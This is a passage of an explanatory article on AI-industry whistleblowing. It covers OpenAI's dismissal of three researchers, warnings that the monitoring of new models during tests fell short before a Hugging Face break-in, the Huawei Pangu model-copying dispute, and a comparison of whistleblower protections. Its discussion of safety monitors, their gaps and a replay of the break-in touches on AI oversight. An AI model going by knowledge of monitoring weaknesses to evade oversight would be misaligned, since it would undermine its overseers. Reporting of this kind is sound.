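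Outsiders would learn more from how OpenAI treats people in other departments who break the same rules. If a sales manager who used disappearing messages with an outside contact got only a warning, the researchers' explanation would become much more likely. Wang's claim may be the easiest to test, because a request to the IT department normally leaves a dated record. A court could demand such evidence. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Musk's company xAI, is suing over a similar complaint. He says xAI dismissed him for raising concerns about the safety of its Grok chatbot.

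On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anybody else for raising safety concerns.

Whether OpenAI treated Korbak, Balesni and Wang fairly is separate from whether it monitors its models well. The Democrats' letter, citing *The New York Times*, says that two employees warned executives about the monitoring of new models during tests, months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is indirect, and after any accident at a large company, there is probably someone there who predicted it. But the reported warning was specific, and the executives didn't deny it in their reported reply. Outside evaluators who had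 deep access to OpenAI in 2026 also reported gaps in its monitoring. Their findings make the warning easier to believe but have little bearing on why the company dismissed the three.

The Democrats' letter also says OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A pause is expensive, so it is better evidence than managers' public statements that they saw a real problem, although pressure from Congress may have contributed to the decision.

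OpenAI said the same day that when it replayed the break-in, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but the company already knew what the monitors needed to catch. An outsider would also need to know how often the monitors raise false alarms.

### The copied models at Huawei

Outsiders could more easily test an anonymous claim about Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In July 2025, someone who claimed to work on its Pangu models wrote on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that colleagues had taken models from two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and falsely presented them as Huawei's own. Nobody could confirm who the author was.

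Huawei had, however, published the parameters of one Pangu model, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Days before the anonymous post, a group calling itself HonestAGI had compared them with the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the numbers varied in each layer of the two models and found that the patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei denied building the model by further training someone else's and said it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used.

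A score of 0.927 is strong evidence only if unrelated models usually score much lower. A reply in the Pangu team's name said that the same method gave between 0.84 and 0.87 for three other pairs of models. If 80% of copied models and 20% of unrelated pairs scored above 0.9, such a score would raise a 10% probability of copying to 31%. If only 1% of unrelated pairs scored that high, it would raise the probability to 90%. Anyone with enough computing power could help establish how often unrelated models do so by running the method on many published models with known histories, without Huawei's cooperation.

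The anonymous post added less than it seemed to, because its author could have read HonestAGI's comparison first. But it described models that the comparison had not covered, including one with 135 billion parameters that the post said came from an older Qwen model. A neutral examiner with access to the parameters could check that claim, but the parameters wouldn't show who ordered any copying or what managers knew.

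### Where an AI insider can report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state (Fortune, 2025). The law turns some vague promises into claims that people can test. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new model, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). An employee would be better placed than a watchdog to know whether the company had done what its framework promised.

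SB 53 also protects some insiders from retaliation. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would create similar protection nationwide. Beri and Baker propose a dedicated office that would also pay for successful tips.

| | Who could use it | Whom they could tell | Subject of the report | Reward |
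|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | None |
| EU rules | Employees, contractors and former staff | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Breaches of the AI Act | None |
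| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Federal authorities, Congress and managers | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with specific and substantial dangers | None |
| Beri and Baker's office (proposal) | People with evidence of a breach, in the US or abroad | The office, anonymously if they wish | Breaches of AI regulations | 10–30% of the penalty |

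All four suit factual claims better than forecasts. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee needs reasonable cause to think the danger is specific and substantial, so a skipped test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might qualify, but a general fear about where AI is heading probably would not.

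SB 53's list of recipients leaves out journalists and independent evaluators such as METR. An employee who took a concern only to METR would therefore probably get no protection from that part of the law, even if METR was the organisation best able to understand the concern. The EU directive protects people who go public, but generally only if official reporting has failed or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool that lets officials ask the insider follow-up questions, which should help when a report doesn't contain enough information to assess the warning.

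Beri and Baker suggest rewards like those the SEC pays, but these might be too small under current AI laws. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. An employee with $2 million in company shares would lose more than that if her report cut their value by a fifth. She would also get nothing if the company had skipped a test without breaking any rule. Beri and Baker's proposals also include visas for foreign whistleblowers and witness protection for people who receive threats.

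The office would also advise people who aren't sure whether what they have seen breaks a rule. This could make reports more accurate as well as more common. An engineer could describe a worrying test result in confidence before risking her job, and an adviser with the right training might tell her she had misread it.
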